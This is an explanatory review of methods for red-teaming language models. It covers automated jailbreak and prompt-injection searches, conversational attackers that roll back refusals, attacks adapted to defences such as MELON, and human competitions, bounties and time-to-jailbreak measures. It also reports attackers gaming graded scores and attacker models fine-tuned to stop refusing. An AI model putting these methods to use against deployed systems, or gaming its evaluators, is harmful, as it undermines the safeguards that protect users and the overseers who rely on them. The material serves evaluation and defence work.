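### Why the score matters

A search can make progress only if its score ranks some failed attempts above others. With a yes-or-no score, every failed attempt gets 0. If a whole group fails, each score equals the average, every advantage in the formula above is zero, and the attacker learns nothing from the round. This happens often on difficult requests. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, a group of ten will fail completely with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. Nasr and colleagues make the same point about evolutionary search, which does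 little more than guess at random when the score is yes-or-no.

Graded scores solve this by rewarding partial progress. If a flat refusal scores 1, a reply that discusses the subject without giving the harmful details might score 3, and the search can build on the prompt that produced it. Hu and colleagues combine several measures for this purpose, including how specific and convincing the reply is.

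In the TAP study, however, a yes-or-no score worked about as well as a ten-point scale. When Mehrotra and colleagues switched to the yes-or-no score, the success rate on GPT-4 Turbo went from 84% to 86%, a difference of one request out of 50. This is probably because TAP's attacker also reads the target's replies, so it can use the reason for a refusal to revise its prompt even when the score is 0. PAIR's published algorithm also uses a yes-or-no score. The argument against such scores therefore applies fully only to searches that learn from the score alone.

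When scores are graded, the attacker may find a way to raise the score without achieving the goal. StruQ is a defence that trains models to ignore injected instructions. To test it, Nasr and colleagues rewarded their attacker when the target became more likely to output a certain phrase. The attacker learned to repeat the phrase many times, because language models tend to continue a repetition. The resulting high scores were poor evidence that the defence had failed, so the researchers checked all their reported attacks by hand.

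A poor evaluator can also make a target look much safer than it is. When Mehrotra and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo as TAP's evaluator, the success rate against GPT-4 Turbo fell from 84% to 4%. The weaker model kept misclassifying failed attacks as successes, which ended the search early, after four or five queries on average. A stricter judge then marked the results as failures.

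### Adapting to replies and adapting to a defence

All these algorithms adapt to the target's behaviour. Andriushchenko and colleagues use "adaptive" in the other sense, for attacks designed to counter a particular defence. They used different templates for different models. One target, R2D2, had been trained specifically against GCG's strings. They found it very sensitive to another kind of template, which succeeded on all 50 requests.

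A test of MELON, a defence against prompt injection, separates the two kinds of adaptation. MELON runs an agent twice, the second time replacing the user's request with an instruction to summarise whatever the agent's tools returned in the first run. If the agent repeats an action from the first run, such as sending the same email, the user's request can't be the reason, so MELON flags the tool output as containing an injection.

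Nasr and colleagues first ran their evolutionary search without giving the mutator any information about how MELON works. The attack succeeded 76% of the time on Llama-3.3-70B, because the search happened to find injections that took effect in only one of MELON's two runs. When they gave the mutator full details of the MELON paper and its code, it quickly produced injections that behaved differently depending on the run, and the success rate rose to 95%.

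The attack therefore mostly succeeded without inside knowledge, but with it the attack failed about four-fifths less often. The comparison covers one defence and one underlying model, and a different defence might depend much more on secrecy. Security researchers normally assume that the attacker knows the design, because designs leak and a defence that works only while secret may fail all at once. Following this convention, Nasr and colleagues also gave their reinforcement-learning attacker the methods section of each defence's paper.

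A tester should therefore report separately which replies and scores the attacker received and what information it had about the defence. For example, PAIR run with its standard instructions against a new filter adapts to replies but was not designed for that filter.

### What a failed search shows

A successful search produces a working prompt that anyone with access to the target can check. A failed search shows only that this attacker found nothing with these starting prompts and this budget. If 90 independent attempts at a request all fail, the tester can be 95% confident that the attacker's chance of success per attempt is below about 3.3%. This limit applies only to further attempts of the same kind by the same attacker, and it can't be calculated this way for an adaptive search, because the attempts aren't independent.

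PAIR and TAP each succeeded on only 4% of requests against Llama-2-Chat-7B in their designers' own tests, and a reader in 2023 could reasonably have thought the model quite robust. Random search later succeeded on every request in a similar set. It used the model's output probabilities, which PAIR and TAP don't use, so the earlier rates may have been a fair estimate of what those two methods could do, but they didn't show how well the model would resist attack in general.

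Claude 3.5 Sonnet allows a closer comparison, since the attackers had only text to work with. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, PAIR succeeded on 4% of requests, TAP on 5%, a set of fixed public templates on 14%, and AutoRedTeamer on 28%. PAIR and TAP, the older adaptive methods, did worse than prompts that nobody had revised for this model, so including an adaptive algorithm does not by itself make a test stringent.

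The attacker model may be too weak. Hu and colleagues ran PAIR and TAP with a small open model as the attacker and gave them the same 120 attempts as plain resampling. Both did far worse than resampling. Against Llama-3-8B, for example, PAIR averaged 13% and TAP 8.5%, compared with 63.5% for resampling. This seems to support the suspicion that much of PAIR's success comes from fresh starts. Yet in three of the twelve combinations of attack method and target, TAP with its full budget did worse than a single attempt. A working search should do at least as well as its own first try, so the low figures may reflect a problem with TAP in this set-up more than a weakness of tree search. Premature stopping, as with the GPT-3.5 evaluator, is one possible cause.

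Tuning can matter as much as the choice of method. In one configuration against Llama-3-8B, Red-TTT succeeded on 66% of requests and resampling on 49%. Hu and colleagues then changed single components of Red-TTT, such as how it divided attempts into rounds or calculated the advantage, and most of the changes lowered its success rate to about that of resampling. A tester who had started with one of these weaker versions could easily have concluded that learning during an attack doesn't help.

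A search may also end too soon. The attacker trained against Data Sentinel failed for a long time before it suddenly improved, and the defence would have seemed sound if training had stopped before then. A success rate that has stopped rising doesn't prove that the search has found everything either, because the search may be stuck on one idea. Nasr and colleagues ran their evolutionary search only once per scenario, saw high variance between runs, and expect that several independent runs would have found more.

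For these reasons they argue that no such test can prove a defence robust. A tester can report only that a serious attempt to break it failed. That result still has some value, depending on how hard the tester tried. The tester can check the search by running it on the same target with the defence removed. If it fails there too, it is probably too weak to test the defence. Nasr and colleagues included this comparison for prompt injection, and their search succeeded in 75–100% of scenarios against three undefended models.

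Nasr and colleagues list xAI's 2025 model card for Grok 4 among evaluations that reused fixed datasets, and cite a 2025 paper on defending Google's Gemini against prompt injection as an example of search guided by a language model. To interpret a low success rate from any automated attacker, including those OpenAI used on GPT-6 Astra, a reader needs to know which model wrote the attacks, how many attempts it had per request, what feedback it received and whether it had information about the target's safeguards. A company can get a lower rate by using a weaker attacker or allowing fewer attempts, without making its model safer.

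## Attacker models that hold a conversation

In a prompt search such as PAIR or TAP, each attempt on the publisher's chatbot starts a new conversation. An attacker model that holds a conversation can ask about the author's earlier books, then about the themes of the new one. If the chatbot mentions a funeral, the attacker can ask how the other characters coped with it. It never asks for the ending directly, and each question builds on the chatbot's previous answers.

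The conversation history can also hurt the attacker, because a refusal stays in it and may make the target more guarded. *AJAR* (Dou and Yang, 2026) suggests that many such attacks fail for this reason, even though the attacker still has good messages to try. A live attacker therefore needs to plan several turns ahead and notice when an approach has failed.

Fixed attacks can also run to several turns. *RedTWIZ* (Horal, Pina and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's system for attacking coding assistants in a competition. One of its attacks is a fixed sequence of five messages that become steadily more malicious. It succeeded in 31.5% to 85% of cases, depending on the target and the type of request. Gradual escalation can evidently work without adaptation, so a tester can't attribute all of a live attacker's success to its ability to react.

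### The parts of the attacker

AJAR runs three published attacks in one system, and all three need roughly the same components. Crescendo escalates gradually, ActorAttack plans around roles, and X-Teaming combines a plan for the whole conversation with repeated revision of individual messages.

| Part | What it does | What the tester should record |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | Chooses an approach, then revises or drops it | The plan and every revision |
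| Memory | Keeps the attacker's own history, including failures | The full history and, separately, what the target could see |
| Conversation partner | Writes the next message to the target | The model, its version, instructions and settings, and any refusals to write |
| Scorer | Marks each reply to guide the next move | Every score, and whether the same scorer decided the final result |
| Stopping rule | Ends the conversation | The limits on turns and retries, and the reason for stopping |

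The separate records for memory matter because AJAR can delete a refused message and the refusal from the conversation and then continue, which Dou and Yang call rollback. They allowed seven turns with up to three retries per turn, so an attacker could send as many as 28 messages for one base request, and a tester who kept only the final transcript could see just seven of them. Rollback usually requires API access, since a person using a chat window may have to restart the conversation.

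If the target can use tools, the record should also include the tools' state. AJAR can give the target simulated tools that return invented results, which influence the rest of the conversation.

Horal and colleagues compared several judges for the scorer's role. One detected 98.8% of malicious code, but more than a third of its alarms were false. False alarms would have led their planner to pursue weaknesses that didn't exist, so they chose a judge that raised far fewer of them but detected only 75% of malicious code. That was a sensible choice for steering the attack, but using the same judge for the final count would miss a quarter of the successes.

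### What rollback and tools change

Dou and Yang tested AJAR on 200 HarmBench requests against a small Llama 3.1 model. X-Teaming succeeded on 65% in its original software and 76% in AJAR. The AJAR version succeeded on 47 requests where the original failed, and the reverse happened on 25. If the two versions were equally effective, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 1% of the time.

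Of those 47 successes, 36 came after at least one rollback. This suggests that rollback helped, but the evidence would be stronger if we also knew how many rollbacks occurred in the failed conversations. Running AJAR with rollback switched off would test this more directly. With Crescendo, AJAR succeeded on 91% of requests, compared with 87.5% for PyRIT, an existing red-teaming toolkit. The split here was 22 requests to 15, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time.

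When the target was given tools, Crescendo's success rate fell from 91% to 78% and X-Teaming's from 76% to 55.5%, while ActorAttack's rose from 51% to 56%. Dou and Yang suggest that tool calls interrupt the gradual build-up that Crescendo and X-Teaming rely on. The three attacks can't be ranked from these figures because Crescendo's results were judged with a different prompt from the other two. The large drops are still a reason not to assume that a result from a text-only conversation applies to an agent with tools.

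### Letting the attacker choose its goal

Testers usually give the attacker a base request. The planner in RedTWIZ instead probes the target, then picks both an attack and the kind of harmful output the target seems most likely to produce.

*Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) replaces the list of requests with written policies, each describing a category of harm. The attacker may ask for anything in the category, and an attack succeeds if the reply violates the policy. The policy also replaces the base request in the judge's formula.

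A developer can't pass such a test by training the model to refuse a known list, and testers can cover a new risk by writing a new policy. Jailbreak-Zero's attacks are single messages, but a conversational attacker could also get its goals from a written policy.

An attacker that chooses its own requests might keep returning to the easiest one in each category. *Jailbreak-Zero* therefore measures coverage. The attacker writes 10,000 prompts for each pairing of one of 14 policies with one of eight languages, and the pairing counts as covered if more than 1,000 distinct prompts succeed. Other measures count the topics among the successful prompts and compare their wording with that of real users. Improving one measure often makes another worse. For example, an attacker can raise coverage by relying on one very effective strategy, but this makes its prompts less varied.

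Coverage also hides large differences between targets. A model that fails on 11% of the prompts in every combination gets the same score as one that fails on 90%. If the attacker chooses different goals for two targets, attacks on one may succeed less often only because the requests were harder. A tester should at least record each goal before the target replies. Otherwise the attacker could treat whatever harmful reply it gets as the goal.

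### Does adapting help?

*GPT-Red* (2026), by Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues at OpenAI, compared independent attempts by an attacker model with sequential attempts, in which the model saw the result of each before writing the next. Both methods used the same number of queries. The sequential attacker succeeded on more test cases, and its advantage grew with the number of queries. The task was to make a target model break an instruction from its system prompt, which OpenAI counts as a direct prompt injection, so the result doesn't directly concern harmful requests. Unlike most studies of conversational attackers, the paper compares adaptation with repetition for the same number of queries.

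For harmful requests, conversation has no clear advantage over prompt search. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) gave Crescendo roughly the same query budget as PAIR and TAP. Crescendo did worse than either overall, although it did comparatively well on the more robust targets. They attribute its original success to its use of GPT-4, then a very capable model, as the attacker.

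### How the attacker's capability matters

Panfilov and colleagues tested this idea about capability with 22 open-weight attacker models and 29 targets, in more than 600 pairs. They fine-tuned the attackers not to refuse to take part, then ran PAIR, TAP, Crescendo and PAP, which rewrites a request using persuasion techniques but doesn't learn from the replies. They used 50 HarmBench requests for each pair and counted a request as answered if any of up to 25 attempts succeeded. Each pair's result is the success rate of its best method.

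They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in 14 subject areas. An attacker's average success rate rose almost in a straight line with its exam score. For a given target, the important quantity was the gap between the two models' scores. To calculate the gap, Panfilov and colleagues transform each score p, written as a fraction, into

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

If the attacker scores a and the target scores t, the gap is

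δ = logit(a) − logit(t).

They fitted a line for each target. The median line, which they use for forecasts, is

logit(ASR) = 1.73δ − 0.79,

where ASR is the share of requests answered. Turned back into percentages, the line becomes an S-shaped curve. An attacker that scores 60% on the exam should succeed on about 65% of requests against a target that scores 40%, 31% against one that scores 60%, and 8% against one that scores 80%.

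The curve fitted for one family of open models, Qwen2.5, also predicted results on newer closed models fairly well. But four early Llama models were much harder to break than expected from their exam scores, and Panfilov and colleagues left them out of the median line. They suspect unusually heavy safety training was the cause. Exam scores don't measure safety training, and newer models may have both higher scores and better safety training, so the curve doesn't show that capability itself makes a target robust.

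The attackers also covered a limited range of ability. The best one scored about 62% on the exam, below all the closed models, which served only as targets. Three of the four methods don't involve a conversation with the target. The forecast for human testers is even more speculative, because it treats a person as an attacker model with an exam score of 89.8%. It predicts that people will become less effective as targets improve, but people can invent methods outside the four in the study.

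An attacker's strength also depends on specialised training, not just general capability. OpenAI created GPT-Red by further training GPT-5.5 to attack other models. On ten tasks that required stealing data through prompt injection, the two models made similar progress on the easy ones, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder ones while GPT-Red continued to find attacks. Scores on a 14-subject exam would probably not have predicted this difference. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that specialised training could produce attackers stronger than their curve predicts.

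### Reasoning models as attackers

A reasoning model writes private text before it answers, so it can plan an attack without the target seeing the plan. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) had four such models attack nine target models. For each conversation, the attacker received one set of instructions and one of 70 harmful requests, then talked to the target for ten turns with no further human help. Three judge models scored the replies from 0 to 5, and only a 5, for detailed instructions that a layperson could follow, counted as a success.

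At least one of the 36 pairs of attacker and target got the top score on 68 of the 70 requests, which gives the headline success rate of 97.14%. If each pair had an independent 10% chance of getting the top score on a request, the rate would still be about 98%. The results for individual models are more informative. DeepSeek-R1 got the top score from at least one target on 90% of requests, Grok 3 Mini on 87%, Gemini 2.5 Flash on 71% and Qwen3 235B on 13%. The four attackers together got the top score from Claude 4 Sonnet on only two requests, or 2.86%, compared with 90% for DeepSeek-V3.

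When Hagendorff and colleagues put the requests directly to the targets, without an attack, no target gave a top-scoring answer to more than 4.28% of them. In the main experiment, each target faced four ten-turn conversations per request, so some of the difference between the two results may come from the larger number of attempts. Although the attackers were called autonomous, they mostly used persuasion techniques listed in their instructions.

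Some researchers claim that the best attacker models now match experienced human testers. For harmful requests, Panfilov and colleagues base this claim on *Jailbreaking to Jailbreak* (2025), by Kritz, Robinson and colleagues, who got models to stop refusing to help with jailbreaking and then used them as attackers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on 97.5% of requests against GPT-4o, which Kritz and colleagues describe as matching expert human red teamers. But when success rates are this close to 100%, attackers of quite different skill can look equal. Any difference would be easier to see on a harder target such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, against which their best attacker, OpenAI's o3, reached 60.5%.

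*GPT-Red* compares people and models at writing prompt injections. The researchers took scenarios from a 2025 contest, removed the human-written attacks and had models write new ones against GPT-5.1. GPT-5.5 roughly matched the human average when it wrote a single attack without testing it on the target, and did better when it could query the target first. GPT-Red did best. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find new scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red doesn't try. The comparison didn't test people's ability to do so, because the contest supplied the scenarios and goals in advance.

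### When the attacker fails

Attacker models have safety training too. *ADVERSA*, by Owiredu-Ashley, Dong and colleagues, reports that ordinary models refuse about 85% of requests to write attacks. If refusals use up turns, a ten-turn test with such an attacker contains only 1.5 real attacks on average, and the target will look safer than it is.

For their pilot study at Montclair State University, Owiredu-Ashley and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model to refuse less often when acting as the attacker. It pursued five harmful goals against each of three targets, in 15 conversations of up to ten turns. The attacker still refused three times, always in conversations with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and each refusal used up a turn. The researchers therefore warn against comparing Gemini's result with Claude's. They suspect that Gemini's refusals triggered the attacker's. If so, discarding the affected conversations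 would also bias the result, because it would remove cases in which the target had resisted. A tester can report the rate both with and without those conversations.

An attacker model can also stray from its goal, which Owiredu-Ashley and colleagues call attacker drift. In preliminary 30-turn conversations, their attacker gradually adopted the target's friendly tone, and by turns 20 to 30 it was producing thanks and compliments with no attack in them. They attribute this to its training data, which consisted of single messages. Shortening the conversations and adding a reminder of the goal reduced the drift but didn't eliminate it.

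The pilot illustrates drift, but 15 conversations are too few to estimate a jailbreak rate reliably. Four ended in a jailbreak, which gives a usual 95% interval of about 8% to 55%, even before allowing for the repeated goals. Three of the four jailbreaks came on the first turn, so only one depended on the attacker reacting to the target. In the other conversations, the scores settled near refusal in later turns. Owiredu-Ashley and colleagues think the targets had recognised the persistent pressure. But a drifting attacker could produce similar scores, so a tester needs to read the late attack messages before concluding that the target resisted the attack.

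The reasoning models failed in other ways. Qwen3 often revealed its strategy to the target despite instructions to keep it secret, and sometimes confused its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes refused to continue once it recognised that it had succeeded. Gemini 2.5 Flash often thanked the target and stopped asking questions, which usually kept it from reaching the highest score. Grok 3 Mini, by contrast, kept asking for more detail. A single success rate reflects both an attacker's persistence and its skill at getting past refusals.

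Attackers may also repeat themselves. In early experiments by Wallace and colleagues, an attacker trained against only one target often settled on a narrow class of strategies. Training against several targets with different weaknesses encouraged the attacker to probe each one, and the attacks it found for one target didn't always work on the others. Two hundred conversations that all use the same idea are clustered in the same way as prompts from one template.

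### Naming the attacker

The four reasoning models had the same instructions, requests, targets and turn limit, yet their success rates ranged from 13% to 90%. A tester who had used only Qwen3 would have judged the targets fairly safe. Because the result depends on both the attacker and the target, a report that doesn't identify the attacker can't support a claim about the target. The report should also mention any training that removed the attacker's refusals.

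An attacker's success rate also depends on whether the target was trained against it. In prompt-injection scenarios that OpenAI kept out of training, GPT-Red's average success rate against GPT-5.6 was below 4%, lower than against earlier models, but OpenAI had used other GPT-Red attacks to train GPT-5.6. The stored human attacks from the 2025 contest also all failed against GPT-5.6, once the researchers corrected one grading error. This is some evidence that the improvement extends beyond GPT-Red's style. However, those attacks were fixed, and a new attacker with different methods could still succeed more than 4% of the time.

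## Human attackers

A person attacking the publisher's chatbot can use the same tactics as an attacker model. People also remember what worked on other chatbots, exchange ideas with colleagues and keep thinking about a problem between sessions. But their time is expensive, and they concentrate on whatever the organiser rewards. Results from human testers are therefore hard to interpret without knowing who the testers were and what they were rewarded for.

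### Four ways to organise the testing

| Arrangement | Who attacks | What they know | Pay | What counts as a win | When they stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house experts | A small specialist team | Many earlier attacks, and sometimes advice from the developer | A salary | An attack that meets the team's own standard | When they find one or run out of time |
| Contracted testers | Trained people hired for a project | What an ordinary user sees | Usually a fee for their time | A reply that reviewers accept | At a time limit for each request |
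| Public competition | Anyone who signs up | The scenario and the goal, but often not the model's name | Prizes | A reply that passes the organiser's judge | At the closing date, or when they lose interest |
| Bounty | Outside researchers | Whatever they can learn about a live product | A reward for each eligible report | A finding that fits the programme's rules | When they earn the reward or give up |

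In-house experts may work for a developer or a government. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a team that has attacked models from most of the leading developers. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the team's work, Davies explains that it looks for universal jailbreaks, which get answers to many different harmful requests. To count as universal in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), a jailbreak must also extract answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. AISI has found such a jailbreak for every system it has tested.

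Gray Swan, a security company, runs large public competitions, mostly on prompt injection. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one held in March and April 2025, in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models. The models acted as agents in 44 scenarios, for example as a medical clerk with access to patients' records. An automated judge quickly ruled on each attack, and contestants could appeal to human experts. The paper also uses "prompt injection" for attacks the user types into the chat, which are closer to jailbreaks as Nasr and colleagues define them. Those direct attacks succeeded 5.7% of the time, while instructions hidden in material the agent read succeeded 27.1% of the time.

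A later Gray Swan competition dealt only with hidden instructions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people competed for $40,000 by attacking 13 models. Unlike real attackers, usually, the contestants could read the whole conversation leading up to the attack and knew exactly which action the agent had to take. In most scenarios, the agent also had to hide the action from its user. Contestants could try an attack privately and read the reply before deciding whether to submit the attack for judging. One success was enough for a win, although many winning attacks failed when the researchers reran them on the same model. The organisers also asked companies to switch off any separate filters, so the results describe the models and not the finished products.

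*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds of this competition in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. It also describes a three-week public bounty for prompt injections against agents in the software customers use. Reflection, one of the sponsors, calls it the largest and most realistic AI red-teaming challenge so far.

Ordinary bug bounties often exclude attacks of this sort. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) describes reporting a prompt-injection attack to several companies whose agents can run code. Cursor replied that its programme excluded prompt injections such as asking the AI to run untrusted instructions. OpenAI replied that its Security and Safety Bug Bounty programmes do not reward problems with the content of prompts and responses unless they have an additional, verifiable effect on the security of a service. Under such rules, researchers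 who want to earn money will look for flaws in the surrounding software, so a lack of paid jailbreak reports is no evidence that the model refuses reliably. Bounties also rarely record failed attempts, so even a programme that pays for jailbreaks usually can't produce a success rate.

### What the prizes encourage

Suppose the publisher held a competition to get the secret ending out of its chatbot and gave the prize for the shortest successful prompt. Contestants would cut words from an attack that already worked, so the publisher would receive many versions of a few tricks. If the prize went instead to whoever revealed the endings of the most novels, contestants would look for a template that worked on one novel and try it on all the others. Neither prize would give anyone much reason to spend an hour on a patient conversation that worked for a single book, so a publisher that wanted to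 know about such conversations would have to pay for them.

Gray Swan's 2025 competition awarded $171,800 in prizes for total successes, for reaching set numbers of successes, for speed and for being the first to break a target. Prizes for totals favour attacks that contestants can reuse. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, one template, with only the harmful task changed, succeeded in 58% of scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Llama 3.3 70B. Prizes for first breaks send contestants to targets that nobody has beaten. A mixture of prizes therefore probably produces a more varied set of attacks than any single kind would, though the competition had no comparison group to test this.

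A large number of contestants doesn't guarantee variety either. Dziemian and colleagues found five families of attack that worked in several scenarios with very small changes. One person supplied all 63 prompts in the largest family, which covered 21 scenarios and nine models. Three other people each supplied all of another family. As with prompts from one template, these 63 successes provide much less evidence than 63 unrelated ones would. For two of the models, successes began to accumulate faster at about the time contestants discovered widely reusable attacks. Some of the success rates might have been noticeably lower if one or two people had not entered.

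The timing of a model's entry can also affect its result. Gray Swan added OpenAI's o3 late in the 2025 competition, after contestants had spent weeks improving their attacks on other models. The organisers warn that the late entry may have raised the success rate of attacks on o3.

The success rates in these competitions look low because they count every attempt, including experiments that contestants did not expect to work. In the later competition, the rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Yet at least one contestant succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds.

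### The Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks study

By 2024, several new defences against jailbreaks had been reported to keep attack success rates near zero, mostly against automated attacks that sent a single message. For *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, researchers at Scale AI, which sells red-teaming services, had people attack four of these defences in conversation. Most of the testers had attacked at least three leading language models before those models were released. All were native English speakers from the United States or Canada with university degrees, and a minority had studied or worked in chemistry, biology or cybersecurity at university level. At least six testers attacked each defence.

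Each defence protected the same small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. RR and CYGNET disrupt the model's internal activity when it moves towards harmful content. LAT trains the model to behave safely while researchers disturb its internal states, and DERTA trains it to stop and refuse even after it has begun a harmful reply. CYGNET was Gray Swan's own closed product, while the other three were open.

The testers worked on 240 HarmBench requests. One person had 30 minutes to get a request answered through a chat window, with no limit on the number of messages. If the target answered only part of the request, a second person started again without seeing the earlier conversation. A reviewer checked each claimed success, and if the reviewer rejected it, a third person could try. A success counted only if GPT-4o also classified the final reply as harmful. The researchers also ran six automated attacks,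 including PAIR and GCG, against the three open defences. The table gives the share of the 240 requests on which each method succeeded.

| Defence | Human testers | Best single automated attack | At least one of the automated attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 5.4% | 8.3% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 35.0% | 68.3% |
| CYGNET | 70.4% | 0% | 0% |

The zero success rates for automated attacks on CYGNET come from its developers' tests, which may have used a different system prompt, so the researchers advise against comparing them directly with the human result. The paper's summary reports a human success rate of over 70% against defences for which automated attacks had single-digit success rates. This is true of LAT and CYGNET, but the human success rate was lower against RR, and DERTA was already weak against automated attacks.

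The testers also attacked a model from which the researchers had tried to remove hazardous biological knowledge. Over a total of 240 hours, their success rate in recovering answers to 43 questions was about 26 percentage points higher than that of the six automated attacks combined. They found these questions harder than the HarmBench requests, probably because they had no technical training in biosecurity. An expert might have done better.

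The researchers published 2,912 of the testers' prompts, from 537 successful conversations. The success rate cannbe calculated from this collection because it omits the failures. It also omits some successes, since the four human rates in the table imply about 685 on HarmBench alone. The researchers removed much of the material on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity before publication, so testers who replay the collection on a new model will cover some of the most dangerous subjects poorly.

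### People or conversations?

The study changed two things at once, replacing machines with people and single messages with conversations. About 92% of the successful HarmBench attacks took more than one turn, so being able to continue evidently mattered. But the testers had no reason to fit an attack into one message, and the study doesn't show how well they would have done with only one, or how an attacker model would have done with more turns. The researchers considered including Crescendo, but its designers had not yet released the code.

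The human testers had another advantage over PAIR, which starts each request with an empty history. With 240 requests and at least six testers per defence, a tester could use what they learned from one request on the next. In a survey after the experiment, one tester described a tactic that often worked on CYGNET but almost never on LAT, and a replacement that worked well on LAT. Others learned which words made RR produce gibberish and avoided them. This knowledge of each defence probably accounts for part of the human success rate.

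The researchers warn against treating the results as proof that people are better attackers. Human testing costs far more than automated attacks, and a comparison at equal cost might produce a different result.

Later experiments partly separate the two changes. Crescendo performed poorly compared with PAIR and TAP in Panfilov and colleagues' tests, so extra turns alone are unlikely to explain the human results. In Wallace and colleagues' prompt-injection scenarios, people had no clear advantage over models. Nasr and colleagues also tested people and a search algorithm on the same 29 scenarios. To measure the effect of conversation on human attackers, testers would still need to randomly assign comparable people to send either one message or many, with the same requests and the same amount of time.

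### Users who automated their attacks

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) seems to favour machines over people. It covers 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on Crucible, a website of security puzzles, between February 2024 and March 2025. Users could type into a chat window or send messages from a program. The success rate was 69.5% with automation and 47.6% without.

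Both figures count one user's work on one puzzle as a single case, however many attempts it took. Users automated at least part of the attack in 347 cases, about 5% of the total. In 160 of these the user relied entirely on automation, and 76.9% succeeded. In the other 187 the user also attacked by hand, and 63.1% succeeded. Since the 69.5% includes a lot of manual work, and people presumably wrote or set up most of the programs, the figures compare people who used programs with people who didn't.

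Users also chose whether to automate, and someone who writes a program is probably more skilled and determined than someone who sends a few messages out of curiosity. Half of all users made 18 attempts or fewer, and 41% never solved a puzzle. The researchers' method of sorting sessions adds to the problem because it started by labelling sessions of ten or fewer requests as manual, so casual visitors who soon gave up would mostly count as manual failures.

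Puzzle difficulty is a less likely explanation for automation's higher success rate. People rarely write a program for a puzzle they can solve in a few minutes, so automation should be more common on hard puzzles, which would tend to lower its average success rate. Automated work also had the higher success rate on 25 of the 30 individual puzzles, but some of those comparisons are very weak because on at least two puzzles only one automated attempt succeeded.

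Automated sessions also averaged far more attempts than manual ones, at 472.5 compared with eight. One automated attack succeeded on its 614th message, long after most people would have stopped. The advantage of automation may therefore come largely from persistence, which is easy to automate.

The puzzles suit this sort of persistence. In a typical puzzle, the model guards a secret string called a flag, and the user wins by extracting it. The site can check the flag automatically, so a program can try hundreds of variations without supervision and reliably detect success. Harmful requests seldom have one correct answer, so a program testing whether a model will comply with them has to rely on a judge that makes mistakes. The puzzle results are therefore better evidence about extracting secrets than about refusal robustness.

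All seven authors work for Dreadnode, the company that developed Crucible, the platform they studied. They also suggest extending the platform in future research. This gives them a commercial interest in the findings, although it is not evidence that the figures are wrong. An independent group could test the claim by randomly assigning users to work with or without programs for the same length of time.

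### Hours to a universal jailbreak

AISI measures how long an expert takes to find a universal jailbreak. It compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. The earlier system took 10 minutes to break, with an attack that was already public. The later one took over seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack. Both attacks worked about equally well once the experts had them, so comparing only their success rates would have shown almost no difference between the systems.

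A simple model helps to explain why a percentage can miss this. Suppose that an expert is equally likely to find an attack in any minute of searching. If the search takes μ hours on average, the probability of success within t hours is

P(t) = 1 − e^(−t/μ).

When experts take an average of 10 minutes to break the earlier system and seven hours to break the later one, an expert who stops after half an hour has a 95% chance of breaking the first and a 7% chance of breaking the second. After 40 hours, both chances are above 99%. A short time limit would make the later system look very secure, and a long one would make the two look the same. The average time doesn't depend on where the tester chose to stop, provided every search continues until it succeeds.

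A single search gives only a rough idea of that average. If each of AISI's times came from one search, then under the same model the 95% interval for the true ratio runs from about 1.1 to 1,600, so the factor of 40 could easily be far too high or too low. Davies, who works on these tests, calls time to attack a "pretty rough metric". The claim that the later system was harder to break has other support, since the public attack was enough for the earlier system and the later one needed a new attack.

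The times also vary within a single model. In an example from Davies, a universal jailbreak for biological misuse took about five hours, and one for other kinds of harm took about 10 minutes. Developers had put much more effort into guarding against biological misuse. A statement that a model "took seven hours to jailbreak" therefore has to specify the kind of request. Among recent models from different companies, some took about 30 minutes and others about five hours.

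AISI attributes these differences mainly to how much developers invest in safeguards. It found very little correlation between models' general capability and their robustness (R² = 0.097) in data from Gray Swan's 2025 competition. This is a reason to be cautious about Panfilov and colleagues' forecast that human attackers will become less effective as target models become more capable.

### Skill and failed searches

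A time in hours doesn't account for what the attacker already knew. The 10-minute search was short because someone else had already found and published the attack, and the figure excludes that person's time. AISI's experts had also been practising for about two years. AISI expects that a novice would take far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack. But a novice who finds the finished attack online may need only minutes to reuse it, so the hours measure only how hard the attack is to discover.

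Experts also improve, which complicates comparisons over time. Davies has found that attackers respond to better defences with more sophisticated methods. If a team takes seven hours to jailbreak this year's model, the same as last year's, the new model may still be better protected because the team now knows more. The same people could check this by attacking the old model again without using its known jailbreaks.

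Studies also measure time differently. Mulla and colleagues count from a user's first message to the successful one, including nights and weekends, whereas AISI reports expert effort. On Crucible, the median successful manual attack took 1.5 minutes and the median automated one 11.6 minutes. Mulla and colleagues warn that users had little reason to automate the easy puzzles, so the difference doesn't show that people are faster.

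The average time to break a defence can mislead if it includes only successful attempts. The Scale AI testers took an average of 13.9 minutes to break RR, 12.6 for DERTA, 16.5 for CYGNET and 17.3 for LAT. By these figures RR looks like one of the easier defences, although attacks on it succeeded least often. The researchers concluded that time and success rate were inconsistent.

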